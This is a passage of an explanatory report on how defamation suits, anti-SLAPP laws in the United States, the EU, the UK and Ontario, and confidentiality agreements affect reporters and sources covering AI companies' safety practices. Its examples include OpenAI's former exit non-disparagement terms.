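Frontier companies have good reasons to avoid defamation suits. If OpenAI had sued Reuters over the "several inaccuracies" it alleged in the Hugging Face story, it would have had to prove that specific statements were false, and Reuters could have demanded OpenAI's monitoring logs in discovery. Threatening sources is easier, because most of them are employees who have signed contracts with the company and depend on it for their pay.

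### When the story is false

False reporting does harm, and companies need a remedy for it. Fifteen attorneys general, for example, repeated Reuters' single-source claim that OpenAI's monitoring systems had been disconnected. Nobody has shown that the claim is false, but if it is, OpenAI probably has no case against Reuters. A reporter who believed an apparently well-placed source did not act with actual malice. Dershowitz similarly had no case against CNN, even though the courts accepted that it had made mistakes.

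Defenders of *Sullivan* accept this drawback because a rule that punished honest mistakes would also suppress true stories that a reporter could not prove in court. The strongest reply came from Justice Byron White, who had joined the 1964 decision and later regretted it. He suggested in 1985 that the Court could have protected the press by limiting damages without changing the standard of fault. A company could then win a finding that a story was false without bankrupting the newspaper. White's proposal would reduce the award, but the Mother Jones case shows that the cost of the defence can be the larger threat.

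A company can still win under the present rule. Dominion, which makes voting machines, sued Fox News for broadcasting claims that Dominion had rigged the 2020 presidential election. In discovery, Dominion obtained messages in which Fox hosts and executives privately dismissed the claims. The judge ruled before trial that the statements were false and left the question of actual malice to the jury. In April 2023, Fox settled for about $787 million.

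An AI company can often correct a false story faster than a lawsuit would, because it holds the evidence. If a reporter wrongly writes that the company skipped a test, it can publish the test log the same day. That is harder when the log would expose a security weakness or describe how to make a weapon. A lawsuit then has one advantage over a press release, because a judge can let the other side's lawyers and experts examine the log while keeping it from the public.

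## How do US anti-SLAPP laws work, and do they hold in federal court?

Mother Jones defeated Frank VanderSloot's defamation suit but still had to pay its own lawyers. Anti-SLAPP laws aim to prevent this by letting courts dismiss such suits early and make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. California's 1992 statute, Code of Civil Procedure section 425.16, protects reporters well in state court. It protects them much less in federal court, where a large company can often choose to sue.

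### How a case runs in a California court

Suppose the AI company in the earlier example sues the reporter in San Francisco for writing that it skipped a promised safety test. She has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file a special motion to strike it. The motion freezes discovery, so she does not have to hand over her notes, though the judge can allow particular requests for documents if the company shows good cause. The court is supposed to hear the motion within 30 days.

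The reporter must show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue, which is easy for an article about the safety of a widely used AI model. The company must then show a "probability" that it will win, and the reporter does not have to disprove anything. California judges interpret "probability" generously to claimants. They ask whether the company's evidence, if true, would support a verdict in its favour, and they do not weigh conflicting evidence. In a 2026 brief to the Supreme Court, the Thomas More Society, a religious-liberty law firm that wants federal courts to stop applying these laws, traces that interpretation to a 1995 decision. The company would have to produce something like a log showing that the test took place, plus evidence that the reporter knew about it or seriously doubted her story.

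If the company cannot do this, the judge strikes the claim and does not let the company rewrite it. The company must also pay the reporter's lawyers for their work on the motion. It still owes those fees if it drops the suit and the court decides the reporter would have won. If the judge lets the claim proceed, the reporter can appeal immediately, and the case against her normally stops until the appeal ends. A reporter who files a frivolous motion has to pay the company's costs of opposing it.

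Jack Poulson, who took down his story about Figure AI after letters from its lawyers, has used this statute in another case. Maury Blackman, a technology executive, sued him in San Francisco along with Substack, which hosts his newsletter, and the nonprofit Tech Inquiry. All three won their motions. Poulson's costs alone were $157,425.75, according to the fee request published by the digital rights group EFF (2025). Blackman argued that the motions overlapped and that he should pay for only one. The San Francisco Superior Court (2025) disagreed, because the fee rule is meant to encourage defendants to hire lawyers. A freelancer who could not pay such a sum can find a lawyer who expects to collect it from the plaintiff.

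Companies also used California's anti-SLAPP statute to defend their advertising until the state legislature stopped them in 2003. Under section 425.17, a business cannot file an anti-SLAPP motion if the claim concerns factual statements it made to customers about its own or a competitor's products to win sales. If one AI company told clients that a rival had skipped its safety tests, the rival could sue without facing such a motion. Journalists and publishers can still file one, although they sell their work too.

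Paid research that stays private has less protection. In *FilmOn v. DoubleVerify* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's anti-SLAPP statute to confidential reports on website content that a company sold to advertisers. A consultancy that grades AI models privately for paying clients could have the same problem, but one that publishes its grades probably would not.

### Which states have anti-SLAPP laws

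By the end of 2025, 38 states and the District of Columbia had anti-SLAPP laws. The 12 without one were Alabama, Alaska, Michigan, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, North Dakota, South Carolina, South Dakota, West Virginia, Wisconsin and Wyoming.

State anti-SLAPP laws differ a great deal, so in 2020 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, published the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act (UPEPA). Under the act, which resembles California's law, a defendant's motion pauses the case and the claimant has to produce evidence. A defendant who wins the motion recovers her legal fees, and one who loses it can appeal at once. At least a dozen states had adopted the act by the end of 2025, starting with Washington in 2021. Idaho, where VanderSloot sued Mother Jones, passed an anti-SLAPP law in 2025.

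New York rewrote its anti-SLAPP law in 2020 to cover almost any public statement on a matter of public interest. The law shifts legal costs (Fritz 2026, *Sue First, Lose Later*) and requires claimants in such cases to prove actual malice even if they are not public figures.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

Anti-SLAPP laws also apply to claims other than defamation. In July 2023 X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had criticised the social network. One CCDH report estimated that ten accounts Elon Musk had reinstated would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue.

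X sued over how CCDH had obtained its data, not for defamation, which would have required X to prove the reports false. CCDH had collected posts with an automated tool, which X's terms of service forbid. X also alleged that CCDH had borrowed another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a company with licensed access to X's data. X brought a contract claim, a claim under the federal law against computer hacking, and two claims that CCDH had interfered with Brandwatch's contract with X and caused Brandwatch to break it. X said advertisers had left after reading the reports, costing it at least tens of millions of dollars.

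Judge Charles Breyer of the Northern District of California threw out *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024) on 25 March 2024, writing, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He struck the contract claims under the state's anti-SLAPP statute, but dismissed the hacking claim under federal rules because state anti-SLAPP laws do not apply to federal claims. Fortune (2024) reported that he also barred X from amending its complaint.

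The main dispute is over damages. Advertisers left because of what CCDH published, not because it had copied posts, and Breyer reasoned that a company seeking compensation for the effects of speech has to meet the requirements of defamation law. X argued on appeal that Breyer had turned its "vanilla" contract claims into a defamation claim it had never made, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). X is right that CCDH accepted the terms of service when it opened an account. But the loss X tied directly to the data access, mainly the cost of investigating it, was far smaller, at just over $5,000 plus lawyers' fees.

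The appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled by early December, according to the Knight Institute's case page, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The institute is a free-speech group that supports CCDH. The judges seemed sceptical of X. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one questioned X's damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

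AI companies also restrict automated data collection in their terms of service. A reporter who runs thousands of prompts through a chatbot to document its failures could break those terms without publishing anything false. If X wins its appeal, AI companies will have a way to claim large damages for accurate reporting.

### The fee in Planet Aid v. Reveal

The charity Planet Aid sued the Center for Investigative Reporting, which produces the programme Reveal, in Maryland, a state with a weak anti-SLAPP law. The center had the case moved to a federal court in California, and Planet Aid tried three more times over two years to move it back, according to a Columbia Journalism Review article from the center's side.

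A federal judge struck the suit under California's statute in March 2021, but only after nearly two years of discovery, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The appeals court upheld her decision in 2022. Planet Aid then agreed to pay $1,925,000 toward the center's legal fees, according to Techdirt's *Some Good News*. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, called it the largest settlement of a fee dispute under the statute. Part of the money went to the center's insurer, and most of the rest funded free legal work by the two firms that had defended the center.

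The fee rule worked, but it took six years. Discovery took up nearly two of those years, and in a California state court the motion would have paused it.

### Why federal courts apply less of the law

Federal courts hearing state-law disputes between citizens of different states apply state law on substance, such as what counts as defamation, and federal rules on procedure. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Shady Grove* (2010), they apply a valid federal rule instead of a state rule that covers the same question.

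Federal rules already give a judge two main ways to end a case before trial. Rule 12 lets the judge dismiss a complaint if its allegations, taken as true, would not amount to a plausible claim. Rule 56 lets the judge decide the case, usually after discovery, if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to resolve. California's statute is stricter than either rule because it requires the plaintiff to produce evidence before discovery.

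In 2015 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge in Washington, concluded that the District of Columbia's anti-SLAPP law could not apply in federal court because it added a hurdle for plaintiffs beyond those in the federal rules. Federal appeals courts covering New York, Texas, Colorado and Florida, among other states, have reached the same conclusion about similar laws, according to a concurrence by Judge Daniel Bress in the Ninth Circuit's *Gopher Media LLC v. Melone* (2025). The First Circuit, in New England, applies such laws. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, still applies a reduced version of that state's law.

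| Protection | California state court | Federal court in California |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to discovery | Automatic | None since 2001 |
| Early test of the claimant's evidence | Yes | None since 2018; the judge applies Rule 12 or Rule 56 |
| Immediate appeal if the motion fails | Yes | None since October 2025 |
| Legal fees if the motion succeeds | For work on the motion | Yes, sometimes for the whole case |

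Fee awards can be larger in federal court. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant whose anti-SLAPP motion ends an entire suit can recover the cost of defending all of it, and awarded $386,938 for work that a state court would probably have excluded. The Thomas More Society notes that some trial judges still limit fees to work on the motion.

*Gopher Media*, the case that ended immediate appeals of denied anti-SLAPP motions, began with a parking dispute outside a San Diego pizza shop. The shop accused Ajay Thakore, who owns a marketing agency, of paying his staff to post more than 100 negative reviews of it. Thakore filed an anti-SLAPP motion, lost and appealed. On 9 October 2025 eleven judges unanimously dismissed the appeal and overruled a 2003 decision that had allowed such appeals. They reasoned that whether a claimant has a strong enough case cannot be separated from the case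 itself, so an appeal on that question can wait until the case is over.

The court acknowledged that some defendants would now have to fight a meritless suit through trial. Under the old rule, an appeal usually paused the case, which spared reporters expense but also let any defendant stall an honest claimant. A trial judge can still allow an early appeal on a particular legal question.

The judges assumed, without deciding, that the statute applies in federal court. Judge Mark Bennett, joined by one colleague, wrote that the right to recover fees is substantive, and that without it claimants would bring weak suits in federal court to avoid paying. Bress, joined by three colleagues, wrote that the court had removed so much of the statute that it was awarding fees under a law California never enacted. The other five judges joined neither opinion. *Gopher Media* preserves the use of the statute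 in federal cases "for now", in the words of the headline of an analysis by media lawyers (Turner, Laidman and colleagues (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP*).

### Berk v. Choy and what followed

The Supreme Court strengthened Bress's position on 20 January 2026. Delaware required patients suing for malpractice to file a statement from a medical professional supporting their claim. All nine justices agreed that this requirement does not apply in federal court, according to SCOTUSblog's *Berk v. Choy*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion treats Rule 8, which governs what a complaint must contain, as a "ceiling" on what courts can require claimants to show about the merits at that stage, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That State Expert-Affidavit Requirements For Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026).

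California's demand for early evidence looks much like Delaware's, so *Berk* is a serious problem for any court that applies an anti-SLAPP law in full, as the First Circuit does. It threatens the Ninth Circuit's version less directly, because that court had already dropped the early test and Rule 8 does not cover legal fees. The remaining question is whether a right to fees can survive without the procedure the legislature attached to it. Bennett thinks it can, but Bress and most appeals courts that have considered the question disagree.

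The Ninth Circuit has continued to allow anti-SLAPP motions since *Berk*. In June 2026 it ordered a trial judge to rule on anti-SLAPP motions in a case that the claimants had already dropped, so that the defendants could seek their legal fees. The claimants were clients of the Thomas More Society, which is one reason it filed its brief. In March a trial judge in Los Angeles wrote that *Berk* had neither discussed California's statute nor overruled the decisions that apply it.

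The Supreme Court has twice declined to decide whether anti-SLAPP laws apply in federal court. It turned away Thakore's appeal on 15 June 2026, according to Mealey's *U.S. High Court Won't Review Dismissal Of Appeal* (2026). Wealthy, Inc. (2026) had raised the question directly in a petition filed in May, in a case about Nevada's statute. The justices refused that petition on 5 October, according to the Supreme Court's docket, *Wealthy, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Spencer Cornelia, et al* (2026). These refusals are not rulings on the merits, so a reporter's protection still depends on where the company sues.

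Congress could remove the conflict, because it has power over federal procedure, but it has never passed a federal anti-SLAPP law. Representative Jamie Raskin proposed one in 2022, and in December 2024 he, Representative Kevin Kiley and Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Free Speech Protection Act. The bill would have brought early dismissal and fee-shifting into federal court, but it expired when that Congress ended the following month.

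### One company, two reporters

An AI company headquartered in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware could sue a freelance reporter living in New York in federal court over a story about its safety testing, if it claimed more than $75,000. For federal jurisdiction, the company is a citizen of both California and Delaware and the reporter is a citizen of New York, so the two sides are citizens of different states.

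The company can sue her in New York, in state or federal court, and probably in California too. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court let a California court hear a libel case against two Florida journalists whose story concerned a Californian and drew on California sources.

If the reporter lives in Oakland, she and the company are both citizens of California, so the company can take an ordinary defamation claim to federal court only if it adds a claim under federal law, such as theft of trade secrets or computer hacking. A judge who dismissed that federal claim early would often send the rest back to state court.

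| Reporter and court | Open to the company? | Halt to discovery | Immediate appeal | Legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Yorker, New York state court | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the suit lacked a substantial basis |
| New Yorker, federal court in New York | Yes | No | No | Judges disagree |
| New Yorker, California state court | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Yorker, federal court in California | Probably | No | No | Yes, for now |
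| Californian, California state court | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Californian, federal court in California | Only with a federal claim | No | No | Yes on the state claims, for now |

The reporter in California is safer than the one in New York, although both states have strong anti-SLAPP laws. A company that wanted to run up the New York reporter's legal costs would sue her in federal court there. New York's actual malice rule would still protect her, because federal judges treat it as substantive law. The rule would help her against a little-known supplier, but a famous AI company would have to prove actual malice even without it.

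She might still recover her fees by suing for them. After a federal judge dismissed the actor Justin Baldoni's claims over a New York Times story, the newspaper sued in New York state court to recover its defence costs. The law firm Greenspoon Marder presents the case as a warning to claimants with weak suits.

Small changes to the facts can determine whether a federal court can hear the case. If the company sued the New Yorker together with a Californian co-author, a federal court would not have jurisdiction. If it moved its headquarters to Texas, it could also sue the Oakland reporter in federal court.

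### Do these laws deny honest claimants a jury?

Critics object that anti-SLAPP laws let a judge end a case that a jury should decide, and two state supreme courts have agreed. Washington's struck down that state's law in 2015 because it made judges weigh evidence, and Minnesota's ruled against part of its law for a similar reason in 2017. Both states have since adopted the uniform act, which lets a claimant go to trial if they have enough evidence to support a verdict. California's courts avoided the problem by interpreting "probability" in that state's law to require only that much evidence.

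That reply does not fully answer the objection, because a claimant may have a good case but not yet have the evidence. Proof of actual malice is usually in the reporter's own messages, which the claimant cannot get while discovery is frozen. A judge can order limited discovery, but the claimant must first persuade the judge that it is likely to produce evidence.

Planet Aid lost even after discovery because it could not show actual malice, and it would have lost for the same reason in a state with no anti-SLAPP law. The judge did find that a number of the center's specific factual claims were false, according to a note that WNYC Studios added to its coverage at the charity's request. The difference California's statute made was that Planet Aid also owed legal fees. Courts do not inquire into a claimant's motive, so a losing claimant owes fees whether it sued to intimidate a reporter or to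 correct the record.

Honest AI companies can protect themselves better than most claimants. When a reporter asks for comment, the company can send her the test log before she publishes. If she ignores it, the company has evidence of actual malice in its own files and can pass the early test without seeing hers. This would be much harder for a company that was never asked for comment or could not share the log for security reasons.

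## What protection do anti-SLAPP laws give outside the United States?

Most countries have no anti-SLAPP law. The European Union adopted one in 2024, but it covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, and many member states were late to put it into national law. The law in England and Wales protects only speech about economic crime. Ontario, Canada, has a law about as broad as California's.

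### What the EU directive requires

In 2017 a car bomb killed the Maltese investigative journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia. She was facing 48 lawsuits when she died, according to an Austrian member of parliament quoted in APA-OTS's *Paket gegen SLAPP-Klagen* (2026). Her case prompted a campaign for a European law, which led to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024). The directive sets minimum standards that member states' laws must meet and may exceed. A reporter generally cannot rely on it against a company until her own country has put it into national law.

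Article 4 of the EU's anti-SLAPP directive protects anyone who makes a statement on a matter of public interest, and anyone whose help is directly linked to that statement. It lists safety among those matters, so a story about how an AI company tests its models would qualify. The directive does not define a journalist, so a blogger has the same protection as a newspaper. It also covers publishers and internet providers that a company sues for carrying a journalist's or blogger's work.

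Under Article 11, a court may dismiss a claim early if it is manifestly unfounded. Once the reporter asks for early dismissal, the company must substantiate its claim enough for the judge to conclude that it is not manifestly unfounded. The company's motive does not matter at this stage. The company can appeal a dismissal, and each state decides whether the reporter can appeal a refusal.

Motive does matter for costs and penalties, which are available only if the court finds the proceedings abusive, meaning that they pursue unfounded claims and their main purpose is to prevent, restrict or punish public participation. Signs of that purpose include an excessive demand, several suits over similar matters, threats, and bad-faith delaying tactics. A partly justified claim can still be abusive. For example, a company might deserve modest compensation for one small error in a story, but a demand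 for millions could make its suit abusive.

Under the directive, courts can order a company that brings an abusive suit to pay the reporter's full legal costs, unless they are excessive, even if the company withdraws the suit. Courts must also be able to impose penalties or an equally effective measure, such as compensation, but the directive sets no amounts. Under Article 10, a court may require the company to put up security for the reporter's estimated costs during the case, so the money is available if she wins.

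Unlike California's statute in state court, the directive does not halt the rest of the case while the court considers early dismissal. This matters less in most of Europe, where courts do not allow American-style discovery. The directive requires an "accelerated" procedure but sets no deadline for the court's decision. Its safeguards begin only when someone goes to court, so they do not help when an editor drops a story because of a lawyer's letter.

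### Cases the directive leaves out

The EU's anti-SLAPP directive applies only to cases with cross-border implications, because the EU's power over civil procedure is limited to those cases, but it defines them broadly. Under Article 5, a case counts as domestic only if both parties are domiciled in the country of the court and every other relevant element is located there. A suit by OpenAI against a reporter in Madrid would be covered. A suit by Mistral, the French AI developer, against a Paris reporter over events at its Paris office probably would not be, unless French law went further than the directive requires.

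The directive also excludes criminal cases. In several European countries defamation is a crime, and a company can bring or trigger the prosecution itself. A fifth of the SLAPPs recorded by the Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE) were criminal, according to a letter from seven press freedom groups published in Komarova's *Austria* (2026). The groups also cited a 2024 recommendation by the Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member countries, that governments protect speakers against every type of legal action, including domestic cases. The recommendation applies to the United Kingdom and Switzerland as well as the EU, but it is not binding.

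### How far member states have got

EU member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the Anti-SLAPP Directive into national law. The country-by-country survey *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists finished laws in only seven of the 26 states the directive binds: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. (Denmark has an opt-out.) Hungary had not started. On 15 July the European Commission sent formal letters to 14 states that had not reported complete laws, including Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Austria, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026). The states had two months to reply. The Commission can follow up with a formal opinion and eventually take a state to the EU's Court of Justice.

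**France** met the deadline with a decree of 30 April that added three articles to its code of civil procedure. A judge can now make the claimant advance money for the defendant's costs and can quickly reject a manifestly unfounded claim. The claimant has 15 days to appeal. A claimant whose suit is found to be abusive may have to pay all the defendant's reasonable legal costs. Granchet (2026), in *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français*, calls the decree minimalist and well short of what France's national human rights commission had recommended.

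**Italy** published a draft only on 9 July, two months late, according to OBCT's *Direttiva anti-SLAPP* (2026). By October the government had adopted a decree. The campaign group CASE Italia said the decree left nine in ten cases unprotected and planned to complain to the European Commission, according to OBCT's *SLAPP, il Governo recepisce la direttiva contro le azioni legali temerarie* (2026). The figure is plausible if the decree covers only cross-border suits. Roberts Lyer and Maassen, in a Council of Europe note on academic freedom, cite CASE's finding that 9.4% of the European SLAPPs it recorded from 2010 to 2023 were cross-border. The directive's wide definition of cross-border cases might cover some of the rest. But the Commission could not easily object to the omission of domestic cases, because the directive does not require states to cover them.

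**Germany**'s justice ministry first drafted a law that covered domestic cases, but the government dropped them from the bill it sent to parliament in February, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/1069* (2026). The judges' association, the Deutscher Richterbund (2026), welcomed the change and said that SLAPPs were largely unknown in German civil courts. Selinger, an expert witness at the parliamentary hearing, called the change a serious step back. The environmental group Umweltinstitut München, in its lobbying entry *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/1069* (2026), says that only seven of 30 requests for help had a foreign link and criticises the bill for ignoring lawyers' warning letters. SLAPPs can be rare in court even if such threats are a problem, because judges never see the cases in which a threat is enough to silence someone.

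Spain's cabinet approved draft laws on 14 April, but the country had no anti-SLAPP law in force on 9 November, according to El Plural's *La Directiva Europea anti-SLAPP que España no ha llegado a transponer* (2026).

**Austria** was also late, but its bill is broader because it extends to purely domestic civil cases, which the justice minister, Anna Sporrer, said were the majority. Parliament's justice committee approved the bill on 2 December 2026, but the full chamber had yet to vote. Courts could make claimants post security for costs and fine those who bring abusive suits up to three times the amount in dispute.

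The first Austrian draft had allowed fines of up to 100 times that amount, according to the letter in Komarova. Under the lower cap, someone could harass a reporter cheaply by suing for a small sum. If Austria's bill had applied to Frank VanderSloot's suit against Mother Jones, the court could have fined him at most three times the $74,999 he wanted, which is less than a tenth of what the defence cost. He might also have had to pay those costs, but neither sum would do much to deter a large AI company.

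The far-right FPÖ opposed the bill for the opposite reason. Its spokesman, Harald Stefan, feared that courts would treat suits over false statements as SLAPPs, because "manifestly unfounded" is too vague. The directive partly addresses this concern, since a well-founded claim cannot be abusive and the claimant can appeal against an early dismissal. But judges will have to decide how weak a claim must be to count as manifestly unfounded, and may do so differently in different countries.

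Justin Borg-Barthet, a law professor at the University of Aberdeen, told members of the European Parliament in November that several states had adopted only minimal measures. He also warned that separating domestic from cross-border cases creates legal uncertainty (Scottish Legal News, *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections*). A defendant may have to pay lawyers to argue about whether her case is domestic or cross-border before she can ask for dismissal.

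### How many SLAPPs there are in Europe

Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025* gives CASE's count of SLAPPs in 43 European countries since 2010 as 1,303. The yearly number was essentially flat, with 166 in 2023 and 167 in 2024. CASE's total rose by 254 from 1,049 a year earlier, but SafeJournalists' *2025 Report* explains that this was partly because CASE also found older cases. Subtracting the 167 suits from 2024 leaves 87 that CASE had previously missed.

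CASE has collected and analysed SLAPP cases with the Amsterdam Law Clinics since 2019, according to Civic Space Watch's *CASE SLAPPs Report 2024*. Its count is probably far too low because it leaves out unreported threats. It also depends on campaigners' judgement of why a claimant sued, which claimants would often dispute. The figures are therefore better evidence of who sues than of how often. In the data up to 2023, business interests brought 42.5% of the suits and politicians 35.5%.

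### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom passed its first anti-SLAPP provisions in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. They apply in England and Wales and cover only speech about economic crime, such as fraud or money laundering, that serves the public interest in fighting it. The defendant must also show that the claimant's conduct is meant to cause her harassment, expense or other harm beyond what properly run litigation involves. If the court accepts this, the judge can strike out the claim unless the claimant shows that it is more likely than not to succeed at trial, which is a harder test than California's. A defendant who loses normally does not have to pay the claimant's costs, although the losing side in other cases usually does.

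These provisions work only through new court rules, which were still not in place a year after the Act passed. For most AI reporting, the bigger obstacle is that the provisions cover only economic crime. That excludes a story that a company skipped a safety test, though a story that it lied to investors about the test might qualify, because that could be fraud.

A wider bill would have removed the limit. Wayne David, a Labour member of parliament, introduced it with the Conservative government's support, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The new Labour government had not replaced it by the end of 2025. Separately, the solicitors' regulator warned them in 2022 against sending letters that make exaggerated legal threats or wrongly claim that the recipient may not publish the letter. Unlike the statutes, this warning covers threats that never become lawsuits.

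### Canada

Section 137.1 of Ontario's Courts of Justice Act, in force since 2015, has no such limit on subject matter. The Supreme Court of Canada explained how it works in *1704604 Ontario Ltd. v. Pointes Protection Association* (2020). The president of a residents' group had testified at a planning hearing that a developer's proposed housing project in Sault Ste. Marie would damage the environment. The developer sued for $6 million, alleging that the testimony broke the agreement that had settled its earlier dispute with the group.

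The defendant first has to show that the suit arises from expression on a matter of public interest. The claimant must then satisfy the judge of three things:

- There are grounds to believe that the claim has substantial merit, which the Court read as a real prospect of success.
- There are grounds to believe that the defendant has no valid defence.
- The harm to the claimant is serious enough that the public interest in letting the suit continue outweighs the public interest in protecting the expression.

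The Court called the third step the crux of the test. If the harm is slight and the speech valuable, a judge can dismiss even a claim that might succeed, which a California judge could not do. The developer lost at every step because the agreement did not forbid the testimony and the developer had shown little harm. In a companion case, *Bent v. Platnick*, the Court voted five to four to let a doctor's libel suit continue because the accusation had seriously damaged his career.

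*Pointes* was a contract case, so an AI company could not avoid Ontario's section 137.1 by suing a reporter for breaking its terms of service, the claim X Corp. brought against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The company also could not move to a federal court that applies less of the law, because provincial courts hear nearly all private disputes in Canada. But it could sue in another province, and most have no anti-SLAPP law. British Columbia adopted a close copy of Ontario's in 2019, and Quebec has its own rules against abusive suits.

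Once the defendant files a motion, the case stops until the motion and any appeal are over. If she wins, the claimant normally pays all her costs, and if she loses, she normally does not pay the claimant's. But the motions themselves have become expensive to litigate. Ontario's Court of Appeal responded in 2023 by saying that the costs awarded for a motion should generally not exceed $50,000. This limit discourages lawyers from turning a quick screening into a trial, but if the claimant does so anyway, a defendant who wins may not recover all her costs.

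### The laws compared

| Law | Cases covered | Test for ending the suit early | Who bears the burden | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive (minimum) | Civil, cross-border, any matter of public interest | Claim is manifestly unfounded | Claimant must substantiate the claim | Claimant pays full reasonable costs if the suit is abusive |
| France, decree of April 2026 | Civil | Claim is obviously unfounded | Claimant, as the directive requires | As above; court can order an advance |
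| Austria, bill of late 2026 | Civil, including domestic | Claim is manifestly unfounded | Claimant, as the directive requires | As above, plus a fine of up to three times the claim |
| England and Wales, 2023 Act | Civil, economic crime only | Suit is a SLAPP and unlikely to succeed | Defendant on SLAPP, claimant on merits | Defendant normally does not pay the claimant's |
| Ontario, section 137.1 | Civil, any matter of public interest | Claim lacks merit, or the speech outweighs the harm | Defendant on public interest, claimant on the rest | Claimant normally pays all if the motion succeeds |

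### Countries with no such law

Several other countries where companies or institutes build large AI models, including Japan, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, have no general anti-SLAPP statute. Switzerland has none either, and Republik had to fight Palantir's suit there under the ordinary rules. Reuters had no such law to invoke against the Appin order in India.

An anti-SLAPP law would change little in China, home to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, because lawsuits are a minor part of the threat to reporters there. The state licenses news organisations and accredits their reporters, and Communist Party officials tell editors what not to cover. Police can detain a reporter for a crime as vague as "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Independent reporting on what happens inside Chinese AI companies falls largely to foreign outlets, whose local sources take greater risks than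 sources in San Francisco do.

### One reporter, three courts

Suppose a freelance reporter in Berlin, a German citizen, writes that a San Francisco AI company skipped a promised safety test. She relies on an unnamed researcher and an internal message. The company denies the story and considers where to sue.

**In Berlin**, the case would be cross-border because the company is American. Suing through a German subsidiary would probably not change that, since the disputed test took place in California. She could therefore ask for every protection the directive requires, if German law provided it by then. Otherwise, she could only ask the judge to interpret existing German law in line with the directive as far as possible.

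Early dismissal might not help her much. German courts generally expect whoever publishes a damaging factual allegation to prove it. If she cannot, she can still defend herself by showing that she checked the allegation carefully, asked the company for comment and presented the allegation as a suspicion. The judge would have to examine her research to decide this, so the company's claim would rarely be *manifestly* unfounded.

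The company could also seek a preliminary injunction, which can take a story offline within days or weeks. American courts would almost never grant one. The directive's safeguards apply to injunctions too, and since 2018 Germany's Constitutional Court has required judges to hear the publisher's side first. Even so, Berlin would be a good place to sue for a company that mainly wanted the story taken down.

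If she won, the company would pay her costs according to a statutory fee table, which often covers less than a specialist lawyer charges. The directive would make the company pay the difference only if the court found the suit abusive, so a company that sued in good faith and lost would not owe it.

**In London**, the 2023 Act would not help her because her story is about safety, not economic crime. Her best protection is the "most appropriate place" test in section 9 of the Defamation Act 2013. England would rarely meet that test for a suit over a Berlin reporter's story about a Californian company, unless the story had done most of its damage there.

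If the company won anyway, it would have to enforce the judgment in Germany. Under Article 16, German courts must refuse if they consider the English suit manifestly unfounded or abusive. This protection is weaker than the American SPEECH Act, which can also block judgments from suits brought in good faith. Unlike the SPEECH Act, Article 17 would let her sue the company in Berlin for the damage and costs that an abusive English case had caused her. Collecting the money might be hard if the company's European assets belonged to a subsidiary.

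**In California**, the actual malice rule would give her the strongest defence on the merits. Because she is a foreign citizen, the company could probably sue in federal court. There, like the New York reporter in the earlier example, she could for now ask for her legal fees, but she could not halt discovery.

She could ignore the suit and lose by default, and a German court would have to refuse to enforce the judgment if it found the suit abusive. The company could still collect in the United States, where it might be able to seize her subscription income if she published through an American newsletter service.

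## How do confidentiality agreements keep AI employees from talking to reporters?

Confidentiality agreements give employees a reason not to talk to reporters at all, whereas anti-SLAPP laws help people after a company has sued them. AI employees routinely sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) when they join, and some make further promises when they leave. The exit agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024 are the best-documented example of how much a company can ask of departing employees.

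### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to Piper's story as quoted in Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The ban on mentioning the agreement also misled reporters, because former employees who declined interviews could not explain why.

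Leaked documents that Piper published on 22 May showed how the threat worked. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Under the terms, departing employees would lose the units unless they signed a general release, which gives up the right to sue, within 60 days. OpenAI then put the non-disparagement clause into the release, so employees could accept the units without knowing that they would later have to promise not to criticize the company to keep them.

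In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign the exit papers. When employees pushed back, OpenAI's staff warned them that not signing could affect their equity. California requires employers to allow at least five business days for legal advice on such an agreement, so the deadline was probably lawful, but it was short for a decision that could cost millions of dollars. The documents also let OpenAI exclude former employees from the sales where they could turn their equity into cash, so it could punish a critic without cancelling the equity.

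Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. He expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the NDA from his time there still bound him.

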